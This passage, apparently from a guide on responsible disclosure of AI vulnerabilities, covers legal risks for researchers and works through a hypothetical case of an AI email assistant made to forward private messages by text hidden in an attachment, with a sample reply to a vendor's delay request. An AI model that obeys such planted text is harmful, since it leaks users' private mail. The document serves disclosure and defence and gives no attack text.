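The legal arguments over an AI flaw would often differ. Lynn had studied Cisco's software, and the dispute over Megamos was about a secret algorithm. A researcher who attacks a hosted assistant usually has no copy of its code, but has accepted the vendor's terms of service and used its computers for the tests, so the vendor could allege breach of contract or unauthorised access. The Boston ruling would be less help to a speaker who attacks a live service from the stage, because the demonstration sends commands to the vendor's computers as well as words to an audience. If the attack exposes a company's hidden instructions or private training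 data, the vendor might also claim, as Volkswagen did, that the speaker wants to publish confidential material.

A vendor's argument that only delaying publication can protect users should be weaker for a hosted product. Volkswagen could not remotely replace the chips in millions of cars, but the company behind an online assistant can disable a feature in minutes. Open-weight models and agents built into devices are closer to Volkswagen's case because they are harder to fix after release.

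A researcher who receives a lawyer's letter should get legal advice before accepting or refusing a new date. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, represented the Boston students. University researchers can also ask their institution for help, though its interests may differ from theirs, as Lynn found with his employer.

### A reply to a request for 60 more days

Suppose a researcher reported a flaw in an AI email assistant on 7 May 2026 and is due to present it at Black Hat on 5 August, 90 days later. An attacker can make the assistant forward private messages by hiding text in an attachment. On 20 July, the vendor asks the researcher to postpone the talk by 60 days, to 4 October. The vendor expects to fix the hosted version by 29 July, but business customers also run a desktop version, and the update for that won't be ready until 18 September.

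The hosted fix needs no extension. The desktop customers do need time, and the vendor has given a date that allows them 16 days to install the update before 4 October. But those customers can protect themselves now by turning off automatic reading of attachments, and they can do that only if somebody tells them. Moving the whole talk would keep them uninformed for another two months. The researcher can answer both needs by keeping the talk and delaying the details:

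> Thank you for the repair dates. I will give the talk on 5 August, but to give desktop customers time to prepare, I will leave out the text of the attack, the part of the attachment that carries it and the method of getting past your filter. I will replace the live demonstration with one on a test assistant that I built. I will send you the edited slides by 24 July. Please send any factual corrections by 28 July. I will publish the full details on 4 October, whether or not every customer has installed the update. If attackers begin using the flaw or somebody else publishes it, I will tell you and may publish sooner. In return, please confirm by 30 July that the hosted fix is live, and give me access to retest it. Please also tell desktop customers by 3 August how to turn off automatic reading of attachments. I will include the same advice in the talk. If the 18 September date changes, please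 tell me what caused the delay and what you have finished. I don't expect to extend the October date again.

If the vendor hasn't fixed the hosted version by 29 July, it can disable attachment reading on its own servers until the fix is ready. If it refuses to do that or to warn its desktop customers, the researcher should still withhold the attack text on 5 August, but name the product and tell the audience how to turn the feature off.

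If the work were also in a USENIX paper due online on 12 August, an embargo couldn't delay the paper until October. The researcher would have to ask the chairs in July whether the published version could omit the same details. Until the chairs agreed, the researcher couldn't promise the vendor that the attack would stay private until 4 October.
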